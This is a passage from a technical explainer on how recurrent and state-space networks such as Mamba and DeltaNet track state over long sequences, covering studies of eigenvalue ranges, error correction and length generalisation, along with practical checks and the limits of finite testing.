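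Grazzi and colleagues then widened the eigenvalue range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1], trained on sequences of up to 40 steps and tested on sequences of 40 to 256. On parity, Mamba's best score in three runs rose from 0.000 to 1.000, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. DeltaNet, whose update matrix is not diagonal, rose from 0.017 to 1.000. On modular arithmetic without brackets, DeltaNet rose from 0.314 to 0.971, but Mamba only from 0.095 to 0.241. Mamba's smaller gain would be expected because its eigenvalues are still real.

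### Fitting the training length is not tracking

Suitable eigenvalues make a solution possible, but training may not find it. Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, worked out exactly which reversible operations a diagonal model with complex eigenvalues can track with a given number of layers. Two layers are enough to track rearrangements of three objects. In their experiments, multi-layer models often failed to learn tracking tasks that they could represent.

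In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) trained thirteen kinds of network on sequences of up to 60 steps and tested them on sequences of up to 1,000. For each kind, the table gives the longest test length at which accuracy was still at least 90%, using the better of the one-layer and two-layer versions after a search over training settings.

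| Network | Parity | Counting modulo 6 | Rearranging three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 60 | 60 | Not learned |
| Mamba with eigenvalues in [−1, 1] | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Recurrent network gated by the input only | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Recurrent network with tanh units | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In every row except the last, the new state is an affine function of the old one for a fixed input. Chung and colleagues prove that such a network cannot both store its states exactly and correct errors between them. For parity, two ones in a row should leave the state unchanged. Applying the update h → 1 − h twice does this, but it also leaves an error of 0.1 unchanged. A nonlinear update can pull nearby values back to 0 or 1.

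Uncorrected errors can accumulate for many steps before they affect the answers. Suppose the stored states are 1 apart and the network drifts by 0.001 per step. After 60 steps the drift is 0.06, and every answer is still right. After 500 steps it reaches the midpoint between two states, and the answers start to fail. In the trained affine networks, the step at which the spread within each state reached half the distance between states predicted the length at which accuracy collapsed.

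The table also shows that a network can pass a long test without being able to count indefinitely. Mamba with eigenvalues in [−1, 1] passed the modulo 6 counting test at 200 steps, more than three times its training length, but it cannot count modulo 6 indefinitely because its eigenvalues are real.

In *The Automaton Underneath*, Howe (2026) found a case where training moves away from an exact solution. The study is small and covers one family of linear recurrent networks, but Howe settled on the predictions before the main runs. The networks learned to follow one of five objects through rearrangements. After training on 32 steps, they had a median accuracy of 100% at step 32 and 20% at step 512, no better than guessing. Removing the term that adds the input directly to the state raised the median accuracy at step 512 to 100%.

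Howe also started some networks at a hand-built exact solution, with the additive term set to zero. Training made the term grow, and accuracy at step 512 fell to 23%. Across four tasks, setting the term to zero after ordinary training restored accurate tracking in 18 of 20 networks of the smallest sufficient size. Those networks had learned the solution, but the additive term made their tracking inaccurate. Removing the term does not work for every task, since counting modulo 3 remained unreliable without it.

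Permanent state also requires more computation. General update matrices allow full state tracking, but *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) describes their compute and memory requirements as prohibitive, so designers look for sparse or structured ones. *M²RNN* (2026) uses a nonlinear update instead and reports strong state tracking and better language modelling than comparable hybrids of attention and linear recurrence. Its layers need so much computation that a model can use only a few. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) found that DeltaNet with the wider eigenvalue range learned to track variables in traces of running code, where transformers failed. But when the state changes were random or partly hidden, exact tracking required a nonlinear step.

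### What can a practitioner check?

The simplest check is to train networks with several window lengths k, or restart a trained recurrent network k steps before each output, and plot the error against k. A curve that levels off suggests that older inputs matter little on the test data.

But such curves usually show average error, whereas the theorems concern the largest error. Suppose the latch receives a pulse with probability 0.02 at each step. Long after the start, a windowed latch is wrong only when its window contains no pulse, which happens 36% of the time with m = 50, 1.7% with m = 200 and 0.004% with m = 500. The average error falls exponentially with m, but the largest possible error remains 1 for every window. The worst cases are therefore worth examining separately, with deliberate tests on long stretches without pulses.

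A second check is whether the inputs stay inside the set the theorem assumes. Hanson and Raginsky's theorem requires a bound R on the inputs' size, and in continuous time a limit on their slope may also be necessary. Both are easy to monitor while the network is in use. An alarm is useful because a single input outside the range can change the system's memory, as with the fuse that blows above 10 amps.

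For a recurrent network, the range of the internal state matters as well. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) proposes that these networks fail on long sequences because they reach states that never arose in training. Mamba-2 language models could handle sequences of 32,000 steps after only 100 further training steps that started from more varied states. This explanation may not cover every failure, since Howe's networks left an exact solution even though they had started with the right states.

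Calculation can partly settle whether a trained recurrent network contracts. A network with tanh units contracts if its recurrent matrix W has norm below 1. If the norm is larger, the network may still contract, and one can search for pairs of states that move apart, as Miller and Hardt did. Such a pair disproves contraction over the block of steps tested, but a search that finds none is inconclusive because it may have missed one.

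The pairs must include states that are far apart. With zero input, the two-ReLU latch x(t+1) = clip(2x(t) + 4u(t)) recovers from a small disturbance in one step. If the state is moved from 1 to 0.9, the next state is clip(1.8) = 1. But copies that start at 1 and −1 stay there for as long as the input is zero. A test that used only small disturbances would wrongly suggest that the network always forgets its initial state.

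### Why no finite test is enough

Approximately finite memory is a statement about every input in a set and every time. A test can refute it for a given window and tolerance with one example, but no number of successful tests can prove it. To see why, add the following term to the leaky average:

the largest value so far of max(0, min(u(t−1000), …, u(t))).

The term is zero for the first 1,000 steps, whatever the input, because the minimum still includes a zero from before the start. The two systems therefore give the same outputs in every test of that length. But after 1,001 consecutive inputs of 1, the term equals 1 and never falls. The modified system is causal, time-invariant and continuous, but it does not have approximately finite memory.

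Even at one fixed length, tests cover very few of the possible input windows. The leaky average needs 44 inputs for an accuracy of 0.01. If each input could only be −1 or 1, there would be about 18 trillion windows, and a million tests would cover fewer than one in ten million of them.

If a network passes 1,000 independent random tests, one can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 0.3% of sequences of the same length from the same source. A claim about all inputs and times needs a proof from the equations, such as the bound on the norm of W. Such a proof is possible for the network because its weights are known, but it does not apply to the system being modelled. For example, a contracting network may fit every record of a latch that received frequent pulses and still fail once the pulses stop.
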